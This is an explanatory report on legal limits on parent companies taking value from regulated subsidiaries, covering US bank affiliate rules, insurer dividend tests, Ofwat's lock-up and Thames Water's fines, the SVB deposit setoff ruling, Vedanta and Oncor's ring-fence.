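The whole credit line counts from the start because the bank may have to lend all of it. After the second deal, the bank can make no more such deals with its parent, and after the third it has $40 million left for the rest of the group. Lending through an outsider would not avoid the limits, because a loan to anyone counts if the borrower passes the money to an affiliate or uses it for an affiliate's benefit.

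The bank must also take collateral when it gives an affiliate credit. The collateral must be worth at least 100 per cent of the loan for US government securities or a deposit set aside at the bank, 110 per cent for state and local government bonds, 120 per cent for other debt, and 130 per cent for shares, leases or other property. For a $100 million loan, the parent could pledge $50 million of Treasury securities to cover $50 million, $36 million of corporate bonds to cover $30 million, and $26 million of real estate to cover $20 million. It could not pledge its own shares or another affiliate's bonds, which would probably lose their value at the same time as the loan.

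Section 23B requires a bank's deals with affiliates to be on market terms, meaning at least as good for the bank as those of a comparable deal with an outsider. If no comparable deal exists, the bank must offer the terms it would in good faith offer an outsider. Unlike the percentage limits, the rule also covers fees, payments for services, and sales of the bank's assets to affiliates.

The limits still allow the parent to take substantial sums from the bank. A dividend is not a covered transaction, so the parent in this example could borrow $100 million and also collect the $140 million dividend. The percentage limits also apply only when the bank enters a new covered transaction. If the bank then lost $400 million, its $100 million of covered transactions with the parent would equal almost 17 per cent of its remaining capital. The bank could not add to them, but the limits would not force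 it to call in the loan.

The Federal Reserve can also grant exemptions that it finds to be in the public interest. From September 15, 2008, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, until October 30, 2009, it exempted certain lending to affiliates against securities. The bank's top parent had to guarantee the affiliate's obligations or give other acceptable security. The Federal Reserve had reason to keep the securities firms in these groups from running out of funding, but it loosened the limit when the affiliates were probably at their riskiest.

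The Federal Reserve may soon change how banks measure some of these exposures. *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed Revisions to Rules on Bank Lending* (2026), a law firm's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a proposal on loans to banks' own insiders, which includes new methods for valuing credit exposure. The Federal Reserve is considering the same methods for section 23A.

### Extraordinary dividends from insurers

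US states, not the federal government, supervise most insurance companies. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, an association of state regulators, publishes a model law that states adapt for their dividend rules. An insurer may generally pay ordinary dividends without permission. Before paying an "extraordinary" dividend, it must notify the state's commissioner, and it may pay only once the commissioner approves or 30 days pass without an objection.

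The definition depends on two figures from the end of the previous year. One is 10 per cent of the insurer's surplus, the amount by which its assets exceed its liabilities under the regulators' accounting rules. The other is its net income for the year excluding realised capital gains or, for a life insurer, its net gain from operations. The insurer adds the new dividend to everything it has paid out in the preceding 12 months, so it cannot avoid the test by splitting a large payment into smaller ones.

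Under the model law, a dividend is extraordinary if that total exceeds the lesser of the two figures. Delaware and California are among the states that use the greater. For an insurer with a surplus of $500 million, the choice matters most in a bad year:

| | Net income of $80 million | Net loss of $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of surplus | $50 million | $50 million |
| Limit in a "lesser of" state | $50 million | Nothing |
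| Limit in a "greater of" state | $80 million | $50 million |

An insurer that has just lost money can thus send its parent $50 million without asking in one state, but must ask before paying anything in another. The "lesser of" test limits dividends when either surplus or income is low. The "greater of" test lets an insurer use the larger figure, although its commissioner has other powers to intervene.

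Under the extraordinary dividend rule, an insurer may pay the dividend if the commissioner does not object, whereas a national bank must wait for the Comptroller's approval to exceed its yearly dividend limit. An overworked or hesitant regulator is therefore more likely to let a payment through in insurance than in banking.

### The English water licences

Ofwat, which regulates the finances of water companies in England and Wales, uses credit ratings. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a company is to pay its debts. S&P and Fitch grade companies from AAA downwards, and their lowest investment grade is BBB-. The lowest investment grade on Moody's equivalent scale is Baa3. An agency can give a rating a negative outlook to warn that it may lower the rating.

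Credit-rating requirements entered the water licences in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when new owners were loading the companies with debt (Earwaker, 2022, *Ofwat's Proposed Financial Resilience Licence Modifications*). At first a company had only to make reasonable efforts to keep an investment-grade rating. From 2006 Ofwat added a "cash lock-up" to the licence's ring-fence. Once a company's rating falls to a set trigger, it may not transfer, lease, license or lend any sum, asset, right or benefit to an associated company without Ofwat's approval, with limited exceptions. The lock-up therefore covers far more than dividends.

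The trigger was originally a rating of BBB-, the lowest investment grade, with a negative outlook. Ofwat's *Decision under sections 13 and 12A of the Water Industry Act 1991* (2023) raised it by one notch because some companies had slipped towards the lowest investment grade and had been unwilling to discuss their finances openly.

| Rating | Until April 2025 | Since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| BBB with negative outlook | No lock-up | Lock-up after three months, unless Ofwat decides otherwise |
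| BBB- with stable outlook | No lock-up | Immediate lock-up |
| BBB- with negative outlook | Lock-up | Immediate lock-up |

The California Commission had to impose its terms when the utilities needed its approval. The Water Industry Act lets Ofwat change English companies' licences without waiting for an application or getting their consent, subject to appeal.

When a credit rating triggers the restrictions, an outside agency makes the judgement, so it is harder to accuse the regulator of picking on a company. But Earwaker points out that the company chooses and pays the agency, and that agencies only rank companies against each other, so a BBB rating does not correspond to any fixed risk of default.

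Companies objected that Ofwat's own decisions affect the ratings. South Staffs Water (2022) noted that most of the sector had gone on negative watch after Ofwat's 2019 price review. Agencies usually revise ratings after such a review and may then leave them unchanged until the next one, so a lock-up could last for years, with Ofwat approving dividends every six months. South West Water (2022) called the proposals one-size-fits-all and thought they might not make companies more resilient. Ofwat compromised by adding the three-month grace period, in which a company can argue that its finances are sound despite the rating.

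Ofwat's other change took effect on May 17, 2023. When companies set or pay dividends, they must now take account of their service to customers and the environment over time, their investment needs, and their long-term financial resilience. A company can breach this condition (P30 in the licence) even while its credit rating is good.

### Thames Water's dividends

Thames Water, which has about 16 million customers, was the first company Ofwat punished under the new condition. It paid £37.5 million to its holding company in October 2023 and declared another £158.3 million in dividends in March 2024. Ofwat (2024) accepted £27.1 million of the March dividends, which went towards pension schemes. The remaining £131.3 million involved no cash. As part of this, Thames surrendered tax losses to other companies in its group, although it could have used them to reduce its own future tax bills.

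According to ITV News' *Thames Water fined for 'unjustified' dividend payments to shareholders* (2024), Thames Water said it needed to make the payments to keep its access to debt markets, and that they were in the best interests of customers and the environment. Ofwat disagreed, saying the payments had extracted value from the company, and proposed a penalty of £18.2 million in December 2024. The Water Report's *Thames spared enforcement but is hit with £18m fine for dividend payments* (2024) reports that this was 0.75 per cent of the relevant turnover, and that Ofwat reduced it from 1 per cent because it had never used the power before.

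Ofwat confirmed the penalty on May 28, 2025, along with a £104.5 million penalty for failures in the company's wastewater business. Farming News' *Ofwat fines Thames Water nearly £123m following two investigations into the company* reported Ofwat's conclusion that the March dividend had extracted value even though no cash had left the company. Thames could not pay both penalties on time. Ofwat (2025) agreed to let it pay in stages, starting with 20 per cent, and Katz (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Katz to Baroness Blower 13 November 2025* that the company had paid that part.

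The penalty was about 11 per cent of the £168.8 million that broke the rule, so it would not by itself make such a dividend unprofitable for a parent. It also fell on Thames Water, while the holding company kept the money. Ofwat said it would recover the value of the tax losses by adjusting the prices that Thames may charge. That protects customers' bills but lowers the income of Thames, which no longer had the tax losses. Ordering the holding company to return the dividends would have undone the damage, but would have raised the difficulties of making demands on a parent.

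The lock-up began only after an agency cut Thames's rating in April 2024, the month after the second dividend. Ofwat had decided a year before to make the lock-up trigger earlier, but delayed the change until April 2025, so Thames made both payments under the old trigger.

In December 2026 Thames Water was still independent, but barely. It owed around £20 billion, and a rescue by the investment firm KKR had collapsed in 2025. LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing* reports that lenders had recently agreed to another £2.4 billion of emergency funding to keep it from running out of cash at the end of the year. A group of more than 100 creditors has offered to write off £6.4 billion of debt, invest £3.5 billion in shares and lend more than £6.5 billion. They would take no dividends during a turnaround lasting almost a decade, and want relief from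 some penalties in return. Thames's board has backed the offer, but *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat* (Wraight, 2026) reported on December 2 that Ofwat had not yet decided.

Parliament's environment committee (EFRA) had already urged the government to refuse. Its *Reject Thames Water investors* (2026) called for either special administration, a form of insolvency that keeps an essential service running, or emergency legislation to take control of the company's finances. It also called for stronger oversight of failing water companies. The lock-up has stopped Thames from paying dividends since 2024, but it could not supply the billions the company lacked.

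### How money still gets out

The Thames case involved a form of payment that is easy to overlook, the transfer of a tax loss. A company with a tax loss can often let a profitable affiliate use it, and whether this hurts the company depends on what the affiliate pays. Suppose a subsidiary loses 100, the tax rate is 25 per cent, and its parent uses the loss to save 25 in tax. If the parent pays the subsidiary 25, the subsidiary is no worse off. If it pays nothing, it has gained 25 at the subsidiary's expense without any cash moving between them. US groups that file a single tax return face a similar question when the tax authority sends a refund to the parent, as in the disputes after the failures of Washington Mutual and Colonial Bank.

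Management fees are harder to police. A parent may charge its subsidiary for legal work, computer systems or the use of a brand. US banks can pay only market rates, but a group's brand has no market price, and no outside firm sells the same head-office services. In such cases the rule requires only good faith, so the bank's managers must judge whether their owner's bill is fair.

Asset sales raise the same problem of valuation. Section 23A limits what a bank may buy from an affiliate, but the bank's sales to an affiliate only have to meet the market-terms rule. If a bank sells a building worth $80 million to its parent for $50 million, it has given away $30 million, and a regulator has to value the building to find out. The English lock-up avoids the valuation because the company needs approval to transfer any asset to an associated company, whatever the price. But the lock-up starts only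 when the rating falls, and loans within a group can cause trouble before then. Ofwat lists an enforcement case from October 2022 about Yorkshire Water's loans to an associated business.

Limits on a subsidiary do not stop its parent from borrowing. Suppose a parent borrows 50 from bondholders and promises them interest of 4 a year. The subsidiary's accounts do not change, but the parent can now pay its interest only if the subsidiary sends it at least 4 a year. The subsidiary's directors, whom the parent chose, know that withholding the dividend could bankrupt their owner. Utility Week reported that the rating agency Fitch had cut Kemble Water Finance, one of Thames's holding companies, from B+ to B, partly because Ofwat had decided to raise the lock-up trigger and tie dividends to performance. Those changes could interrupt the payments that Kemble's lenders relied on.

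The simplest way around any trigger is to pay the dividend before the trigger is met. A parent that sees trouble coming may be able to do this, and it often knows more than the rating agency or the regulator. Directors with no ties to the parent could refuse a dividend at any time, and those at the Texas utility Oncor have that power. Condition P30 also applies at all times, but Ofwat uses it to judge dividends after the company has paid them. It still improves on a trigger because the board has to expect questions about every dividend.

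### Whether the limits raise the cost of equity

Companies reply that customers would eventually pay for these protections. Investors buy shares for the income, so they will want a higher return if a regulator can stop that income for years, and water prices include an allowance for that return. On £5 billion of shareholders' money, one extra percentage point of return would cost £50 million a year.

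The argument is sound but incomplete. During a lock-up, the money stays in a company that the shareholders still own, and they can collect it when the rating recovers. They lose the money if the company fails and its losses use it up, but without the lock-up those losses would fall on creditors or customers. A company can also make a lock-up less likely by borrowing less, which makes its shares safer and should lower the return investors ask for.

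Figures from the water industry are inconclusive. Ofwat reported that dividends fell from £1.4 billion to £1 billion in the 2023–24 financial year, when condition P30 was new, for a range of reasons. It also counted £4.6 billion of new equity investment, so the condition had not deterred investors altogether. Ofwat's *New bonus rule blocks £4m in first year of operation* reports that nine companies declared no dividend for 2024–25, and that 12 of the 16 had at least one rating of BBB+ or better. Most companies are therefore far from the lock-up, which should add little to their cost of equity.

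The objection is stronger against condition P30. An investor can look up a company's rating and see how close it is to a lock-up, but has to guess how Ofwat will judge the company's service. Ofwat has published a draft list of the factors it considers, which helps, and says it supports dividends that reflect good performance. An investor who doubts that assurance will still want a higher return for the uncertainty.

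## Parent liability for mismanaging the subsidiary: Silicon Valley Bank

A parent can also harm its subsidiary by running it badly. If the subsidiary fails, whoever takes over its legal claims can sue the parent for the damage, but a judgment is worth little when the parent is bankrupt too. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, was an exception because it held its parent's money. When the bank failed in March 2023, its parent, SVB Financial Group, had about $2 billion on deposit there, and the FDIC, as the bank's receiver, refused to pay most of it back. On August 28, 2026, a federal judge in California let the receiver keep the money, because the parent owed the bank more for mismanagement than the bank owed the parent.

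### The frozen deposit

California's banking regulator closed the bank on March 10, 2023. Two days later, the Treasury Secretary invoked an exception for risks to the whole financial system, which let the FDIC protect deposits above the insured limit. The receiver moved the deposits to a bridge bank, a temporary bank that the FDIC sets up, and the parent began withdrawing its money. Around March 15, the receiver took the parent's accounts back from the bridge bank to stop the withdrawals. The parent filed for bankruptcy on March 17, claiming that the bank still owed it $1.93 billion.

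According to bankregblog's *FDIC Lays Out a Case Against Former SVB Officers and Directors*, the parent mainly argued that the government's rescue had covered all depositors, including the parent. The receiver replied that it had a right of setoff, which lets two parties who owe each other money subtract one debt from the other. A deposit is a debt the bank owes the depositor, so if the parent owed the bank damages, the receiver could deduct them from the parent's deposit.

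Setoff matters most when one side is bankrupt. Suppose a bankrupt parent's only asset is a deposit of 100 at its failed bank, and the parent owes the bank 100 in damages and bondholders 300. If the receiver hands over the deposit and then claims its damages, it shares the 100 with the bondholders and gets back 25. With setoff, it keeps the 100 and the bondholders get nothing.

The Bankruptcy Code preserves a creditor's right of setoff if the two debts are between the same parties and both arose before the bankruptcy. There are several exceptions (Jones Day, 2024). For example, a creditor cannot set off a debt it took on to gain that right in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, while the other company was insolvent. The parent relied on this exception, but Martin Glenn, the New York bankruptcy judge, ruled that it did not apply.

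The parent also argued that the FDIC had missed the September 14, 2023 deadline for government creditors to file claims in the bankruptcy. The FDIC knew the date and chose not to file, saying it was still investigating. The parent's reorganisation plan then barred setoff by anyone who had not filed. A committee of the parent's creditors accused the FDIC of staying out of the bankruptcy to find a more favourable court and delay proving its case.

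In August 2024, Glenn's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Sustaining the Objection* ruled that the FDIC did not have to file a claim, because it was only trying to reduce what it would have to pay, not asking for a share of the parent's assets. Glenn acknowledged that some courts see no difference between the two. The parent appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, which ruled for the FDIC on September 9, 2026, as Russ (2026) reported in *2nd Circ. Says FDIC Need Not File Claim To Save SVB Setoff*. If the FDIC had lost, it would have had to repay the deposit whatever the parent had done to the bank. But by not filing, it limited itself to setoff, which could never bring it more than the deposit, however large the damages.

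The parent had meanwhile sued the FDIC in California in March 2024. Its bankruptcy plan took effect that November, and SVB Financial Trust, which collects money for the parent's creditors, took over the case. In May 2025 the two sides agreed that the receiver owed $1.71 billion, less whatever it could prove the parent owed the bank. The trust dropped its other claims, including the one about the rescue. The trial was therefore almost entirely about the parent's conduct, and the receiver had the burden of proof.

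### What the officers did

Judge Beth Labson Freeman heard the case over three weeks, ending on July 17, 2026, and wrote a 206-page opinion. According to Legge's *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust's $1.71B Deposit*, she traced the losses to the pandemic years. The bank's deposits grew from roughly $50 billion in 2018 to almost $200 billion in 2021, and more than 90 per cent of this money was uninsured. The officers put much of it into long-term securities with very low fixed interest rates.

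A bond loses value when interest rates rise, because it keeps paying the old rate. If a ten-year bond of 100 pays 1.5 a year and new ones pay 4, the old one is worth about 80. The bank had close to $100 billion in securities that yielded 1.5 per cent when market rates had reached 4 per cent. It classed them as held to maturity, which let it leave their fall in value out of its reported profits. Freeman concluded that the officers had used this label to draw attention away from the losses.

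The group estimated how far the bank's economic value, roughly what its assets were worth at current interest rates less its debts, would fall if rates changed. The board had approved a limit on this figure, and a treasury policy required a plan to reduce the risk whenever the bank exceeded it. The bank was over the limit in the first three quarters of 2021, but despite this warning its officers bought another $32.7 billion of long-term securities in that period and never produced the plan.

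The officers testified that they had doubted the model behind the measure, but Freeman found that this was a pretext. They also said they had followed the advice of two outside firms, BlackRock and Curinos. She found that the officers had repeatedly acted against the firms' recommendations and had hired the firms to make their own decisions look legitimate.

In July 2022 the officers ended the bank's interest-rate hedges, contracts that gain value as rates rise, but kept the securities that the hedges had protected. In December they recommended that the bank pay its parent a dividend.

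| Decision | Finding | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Buying more long-term securities while over the risk limit | Breach of duty by the officers | At least $4.52 billion |
| Keeping securities after ending their hedges | Breach of duty by the officers | About $636 million |
| Paying a dividend to the parent in December 2022 | Breach of duty by the officers, and a voidable transfer | $294 million |

The total is about $5.45 billion, more than three times the $1.71 billion deposit. Even if an appeal court cut the largest figure by four-fifths, the receiver would still keep the whole deposit. The receiver's damages expert, Kenneth Malek, calculated the largest figure by comparing the bank's results with those of a hypothetical bank that stayed within its limits. The trust did not rebut his testimony.

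According to Law360's *FDIC Says Excessive Risk Dooms SVB's $1.7B Claim*, the trust instead argued that an "unprecedented" bank run had caused the losses, and that some of them existed only on paper because the bank had not sold the securities. Freeman replied that courts regularly award damages for unrealised losses, and that all the losses came before the bank failed. She accepted Malek's view that the bank would have had to sell these securities even without a run. She also found that the receiver later got a fair price for them. Keeping them would have cost at least $2 billion a year, because they earned less than it cost to finance them.

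The receiver only had to show that the bank lost money on its securities because its officers ignored the limits. It did not argue that the mismanagement caused the bank to fail, which would have been harder to prove because a bank run can have many causes and the trust could have pointed to the others at trial.

Freeman also found that the officers had chased short-term yields to raise the parent's earnings and share price, and thereby their own pay. Daniel Beck, the chief financial officer, received a bonus of about $1.4 million for 2021, his highest ever. According to Banking Dive, Freeman wrote that the officers took excessive risk "for the benefit of the Holding Company and adversely to the Bank". This made it a breach of the duty of loyalty as well as the duty of care.

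### Why the officers were liable and the directors were not grossly negligent

California's business judgment rule stops courts from second-guessing decisions that directors make in good faith and after reasonable inquiry. The trust wanted the same protection for the officers, arguing that California's Supreme Court would probably follow Delaware, where it said courts had recently applied a similar standard to officers. In February 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting FDIC’s Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). The California statute mentions only directors, and courts applying California law had consistently refused to extend the rule to officers. The officers therefore had to meet the standard of an ordinarily prudent banker, and simple negligence was enough to make them liable.

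Freeman applied a more lenient standard to the directors, asking whether they had been grossly negligent, which is a much more serious failure of care. She found that they had not been grossly negligent in approving the dividend, because they were returning to the bank's pre-pandemic policy and stayed within the limits of its capital policy. She did not excuse the officers who recommended the dividend, concluding that the "only conceivable bases" for their advice were to help the parent at the bank's expense.

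The trust argued that the directors' approval protected the officers too, but she held that officers cannot gain the directors' protection by involving them in a decision. If they could, a management team that served the parent could protect almost any payment by sending it to the board first. The directors had not approved the securities purchases that broke the risk limits, so the argument would have failed for those purchases anyway.

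The finding that the dividend was voidable did not depend on carelessness. ArentFox Schiff, which represented the receiver at trial, describes the claim as constructive fraudulent transfer, which requires no proof that anyone meant to cheat creditors. A company gets nothing back for a dividend, so the dispute is usually about how weak the company was when it paid. Freeman found that the bank's assets were unreasonably small for its business. Its equity was $303 million, less than 1 per cent of its balance sheet, up from minus $790 million that September. These figures presumably count the securities at market value, since the bank still met its regulators' capital requirements.

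The bank was therefore barely solvent when it paid. The receiver only had to show that the bank was too weak, whereas the creditors who recovered money from Sequana had to prove the payer's purpose.

The parent wanted the $294 million to buy back its own shares, which had fallen from $755 to $230 in 13 months. Beck wrote that "even a token buyback could be seen as a signal to the markets". The receiver had also accused the parent of paying the bank too little for warrants, which are rights to buy shares. bankregblog reported that the receiver, in an early filing, put the damage from the warrants at $130 million or more, and from the hedges at $725 million or more, somewhat above the amount Freeman later accepted.

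### How the liability reached the parent

The officers' breaches of duty did not automatically make the parent liable. The receiver offered two separate theories, and Freeman accepted both.

One was agency, under which a company is generally liable for wrongs that its agents commit while acting for it. Beck and his colleagues held posts at both the parent and the bank, so the court had to decide which company they were acting for when they managed the bank's securities.

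The trust relied on a presumption from *Bestfoods*, the 1998 case about the polluted chemical plant. People often hold posts in both a parent and its subsidiary, and the US Supreme Court said that they can "change hats" between the two. When they do the subsidiary's business, courts should presume that they are acting for the subsidiary. Otherwise a parent could become liable for most of what its subsidiary did merely by sharing executives with it, and limited liability would give parents little protection. The court added that the presumption weakens as the officers' conduct departs from normal corporate behaviour, and is weakest when they plainly harm the subsidiary and benefit the parent.

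Freeman held that the presumption could not help the trust. The subsidiary in *Bestfoods* had officers who set its policies without the parent's input, but Silicon Valley Bank had no policies, treasury department, committees or officers independent of its parent. The parent's officers made up the committee that managed the bank's assets and debts, and they worked under policies for the whole group. She found that they had acted "with their Holding Company hats tightly secured", and that the parent had chosen to run the bank in this way and "must live with the consequences".

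The facts would also have weakened the presumption under the Supreme Court's own reasoning, since Freeman had found that the officers sacrificed the bank's interests to the parent's. But her emphasis on the bank's lack of independent management could affect more companies, because many US banking groups use the same people and committees for the parent and the bank. Her decision does not bind other judges, but receivers can cite it against any group organised like this one.

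The other theory was that the parent had aided and abetted the officers. Someone who knows that another person is committing a wrong and gives substantial help can also be liable for it. The receiver had to show that people at the top of the parent knew. It proved that the chief executive, Gregory Becker, the chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, and the parent's finance, risk and compensation committees all knew that the bank was over its risk limits. The parent's own rules required them to challenge the managers. Freeman found that Izurieta had "virtually abdicated" her role, and that the compensation committee had encouraged the risk by linking pay to the parent's performance and share price.

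The trust objected that a company cannot aid its own agents, since legally it acts only through them. California law generally protects a company and its agents from being treated as each other's accomplices, but Freeman held that the protection did not apply because the officers had breached duties they owed separately to the bank. She also held that a person can aid and abet negligence under California law. The negligence holding is probably the easiest part of her reasoning to attack, because knowingly helping someone to be careless is an odd idea. But an appeal on this point alone would not change the result, because the parent would still be liable under the agency theory.

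The receiver lost only on its unclean hands defence, which would have barred the trust's claim because of the parent's own misconduct. The defence required clear and convincing evidence of a wilful act that violates conscience, and Freeman found that the parent's conduct fell short of this. Her finding did not affect the outcome because the setoff already exceeded the deposit.

### What made the recovery possible

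The receiver relied on tort, agency, voidable transfer and setoff, none of which depended on the parent's unsettled duty to be a source of strength. It only needed to prove that the parent had done wrong, a question courts are used to deciding.

The FDIC's recovery also depended on the parent's money already being in the bank. When the FDIC claimed a similar sum from IndyMac's bankrupt parent, it recovered almost nothing. Here it kept $1.71 billion because it did not have to share the money with anyone else. The judgment does not stop a parent from keeping its cash at another bank to avoid the same outcome.

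The other condition was that the bank lacked its own management. A parent now has a reason to give its bank a treasury department, a risk committee and officers who do not work for the parent. They would be better placed to refuse a harmful purchase or dividend. But a parent could instead set up these bodies on paper and keep directing them informally, which would make its role harder to prove. It could also try to know less about the bank, since what the parent's committees knew in this case helped to make it liable. Knowing less is harder for a large group, because federal rules require the parents of large banks to oversee risk across the whole group.

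The parent's creditors, mostly bondholders, bear the cost of the judgment. They did not run the bank, and they had hoped to share the $1.71 billion. Legge describes the deposit as the largest source of recoveries the trust had left. The officers may still have to pay too. In October 2025 another judge of the same court, Noël Wise, allowed a separate FDIC suit against Becker, Beck and more than a dozen other former executives and board members to proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank’s Failure* (2025) reported.

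### Negligence by the parent in English law

English law offers another way to hold a parent liable, without proving that officers breached a duty to the subsidiary. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), some 1,800 Zambian villagers sued the owner of a copper mine and its UK parent, Vedanta Resources, alleging that the mine had polluted their water and land. The UK Supreme Court let the claim against the parent go ahead, holding that a parent can owe a duty of care directly to people whom its subsidiary harms, under the ordinary rules of negligence. Owning the subsidiary is not enough to create this duty, which depends on how far the parent took over, supervised or advised on the management of the activity that did the harm.

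Group-wide policies can create such a duty, for example if the parent takes active steps to make the subsidiary follow them. A parent that publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries may even be liable for failing to do so. On this approach, it matters much less whether an executive was acting for the parent or the subsidiary, because a court looks at what the parent did or said it would do. The judges decided only that the villagers had an arguable case, and the companies settled in 2021 without admitting liability.

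A bank's depositors would find this route harder to use than the villagers did. English courts seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, which is all that depositors suffer, while the villagers complained of damage to their health and land. Depositors would also have to collect any damages from the parent, so their claim would be worth most against a parent that is still solvent.

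## Legal separation of a utility from its owners: Oncor in Texas

Oncor, which runs the largest network of power lines in Texas, has had a mostly independent board since private investors bought its parent with borrowed money in 2007. Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, had no managers of its own who could refuse its parent. Oncor's parent went bankrupt in April 2014, but Oncor did not. The state's regulators have since insisted on the same kind of separation from every would-be buyer.

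### The 2007 buyout

In October 2007 the investment firms KKR and TPG and an arm of Goldman Sachs bought TXU Corp. for $45 billion and renamed it Energy Future Holdings. The purchase was the largest leveraged buyout in US history, according to *Energy Future files for bankruptcy, company splitting up* (2014). In a leveraged buyout, the buyers pay mostly with loans that the purchased company then has to repay. The group owned power stations and a retail electricity business, whose profits depended heavily on the price of natural gas. It also owned Oncor, which earned regulated rates for delivering power, regardless of which company sold it.

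A parent company may be tempted to use a utility's steady income to repay its own loans. TCAP, a coalition that buys power for more than 160 Texas cities and other public bodies, credits the cities and regulators with insisting on protection for Oncor. The buyers of Oncor's parent offered a list of commitments, then added more in a settlement with the cities, customer groups and the staff of the Public Utility Commission of Texas. The commission adopted the commitments in its final order of April 2008.

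The ring-fence surrounds Oncor and its parent, Oncor Holdings, which owns about 80 per cent of it. Oncor Holdings belonged to another intermediate company that borrowed heavily, and that company belonged to Energy Future Holdings. Both of these owners were outside the fence.

| Part of the ring-fence | Danger it answers |
|---|---|
| Oncor Holdings, a company between Oncor and its indebted owners | Creditors who take over the owners' shares gain direct control of the utility |
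| An independent majority on the boards of Oncor and Oncor Holdings | The parent's executives run the utility for the parent |
| The directors' power to stop dividends | The parent drains the utility's cash |
| A ban on loans, guarantees and shared credit lines | The parent's default becomes the utility's problem |
| Separate books, bank accounts, debt, name and headquarters | A bankruptcy court treats the companies as one |
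| An outside shareholder with 19.75 per cent | No other owner has a reason to object when the parent helps itself |

Under the settlement, as set out in the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order on Rehearing*, an independent director could have no disqualifying ties to the buyers, or to the five banks that financed them, until those banks had sold the debt. The rule covered the banks because a parent's lenders want dividends from the utility as much as the parent does.

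Oncor's board had the sole right to set dividends. Until the end of 2012, Oncor could pay out no more than it had earned since the buyout. A separate limit kept its debt at or below 60 per cent of its total capital, the share the commission assumed when it set rates. At the end of March 2014 its debt was 58.4 per cent, so it could have borrowed only about 1.6 per cent of its total capital to pay a dividend before reaching the limit.

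The ban on credit support applies in both directions, so Oncor cannot lend to the rest of the group or borrow from it. Oncor also arranged its own credit line. Many loan agreements contain a cross-default clause, which lets a lender demand repayment if a related company defaults. The clause in Oncor's credit line covered only Oncor and its own subsidiary, so a default by the parent did not trigger it.

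In November 2008, Oncor gained an outside shareholder when it sold 19.75 per cent of itself to Texas Transmission, a company controlled by a Canadian pension fund and a Singapore state investor. Delaware's *Anadarko* ruling lets directors of a wholly owned company serve its only owner. That reasoning does not apply when there is a second owner, who loses almost 20 cents of every dollar that an unfair deal takes out of the utility. Texas Transmission can also veto dividends and, in some circumstances, budgets. But the sale proceeds went to Oncor's existing owner, because the settlement let Oncor pay them out without counting them towards the dividend limit.

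### How a parent's bankruptcy could reach the utility

When a parent files for bankruptcy, its shares in a subsidiary come under the court's control. The subsidiary's own property does not, unless the subsidiary also enters bankruptcy or the court orders substantive consolidation. In substantive consolidation, the court pools the assets and debts of separate companies and has all their creditors paid from the pool.

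Suppose a utility has assets of 100 and debts of 60. Its parent owns all the shares and has other assets of 50, but owes 150.

| Paid to | Companies stay separate | Court merges them |
|---|---|---|
| Utility's creditors, owed 60 | 60 | 43 |
| Parent's creditors, owed 150 | 90 | 107 |

If the companies stay separate, the utility's creditors are paid first and the remaining 40 goes to the parent. If the court merges them, all creditors recover about 71 per cent of what they are owed. The parent's creditors would receive 17 more in a merger, so they have a reason to ask for one.

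US bankruptcy courts rarely merge the assets and debts of related companies. Whoever asks for a merger generally has to show that creditors had dealt with the companies as a single business, or that the companies' affairs are so entangled that separating them would hurt the creditors. Separate accounts, loans and premises weaken both arguments. The Texas settlement also required Oncor and the rest of the group to warn new lenders that the companies were separate, and to try to get the lenders to acknowledge this in writing. A lender that had signed such a statement would find it hard to argue later that it relied on the whole group. An outside shareholder also makes a merger less likely, because a merger would use its investment to pay the debts of companies it never owned.

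Lenders to ring-fenced companies often also want a non-consolidation opinion, which the National Law Review describes as a reasoned legal opinion from the borrower's lawyers. It predicts what a court would do but does not bind the court.

A parent might also try to put a solvent utility into bankruptcy, perhaps to delay its lenders or to sell it as part of the group. The parent cannot file on the utility's behalf, because the decision belongs to the utility's board. A board of the parent's own executives would readily agree to file, but at Oncor the parent would have to persuade independent directors. Creditors can sometimes force a company into bankruptcy, so the settlement also required Oncor to ask new lenders to promise not to do so.

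### What happened in 2014

Natural gas prices fell from mid-2008, which lowered wholesale power prices. By April 2014 the generation business was skipping interest payments, according to Energy Future Holdings' *Form 10-K*. On April 29 the parent and most of its subsidiaries, including the intermediate company directly above the ring-fence, filed for chapter 11, but Oncor Holdings and Oncor did not.

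The Texas Tribune's *Energy Future Holdings Files for Bankruptcy* (2014) put the group's borrowings at about $40 billion. Treasury & Risk's *Energy Future Reaches Bankruptcy Deal* (2014) reported that the petition listed total debts of $49.7 billion. The figures for the utility come from Oncor's report for the first quarter of 2014.

| | Bankrupt companies | Oncor |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowings | About $31 billion on the generation side and $7.7 billion at the company above the fence | About $6.5 billion |
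| S&P's company rating before the bankruptcy | CCC for the holding company of the generation business | BBB+ |
| Ratings of secured debt on May 1, 2014 | In bankruptcy | A from S&P, BBB+ from Fitch, Baa3 from Moody's |

S&P confirmed Oncor's secured rating on the day its parent filed for bankruptcy and changed only the outlook. Oncor had about $1.4 billion unused on its own credit line at the end of March, and it spent $1.1 billion on its network that year.

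Oncor continued to do ordinary business with the rest of the group despite the ring-fence. The generation and retail side still provided a quarter of Oncor's revenue in 2014, mostly as fees for delivering power. When the group filed for bankruptcy, it owed Oncor about $129 million, more than Oncor had earned in the first quarter, and bankruptcy law stopped Oncor from collecting it. The judge then let the group pay certain bills from before the filing to keep its operations stable. Oncor Holdings' *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2014 report that Oncor recovered $127 million of this. The ring-fence did not guarantee the recovery, which depended on the judge's permission.

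Dividends also continued. On April 30, the day after the bankruptcy filing, Oncor's board declared a $57 million payment to its owners, which Oncor made on May 1. Over the whole year, Oncor Holdings passed $202 million up to its parent, out of profits of $349 million. The directors had the power to stop these payments but evidently thought Oncor could afford them.

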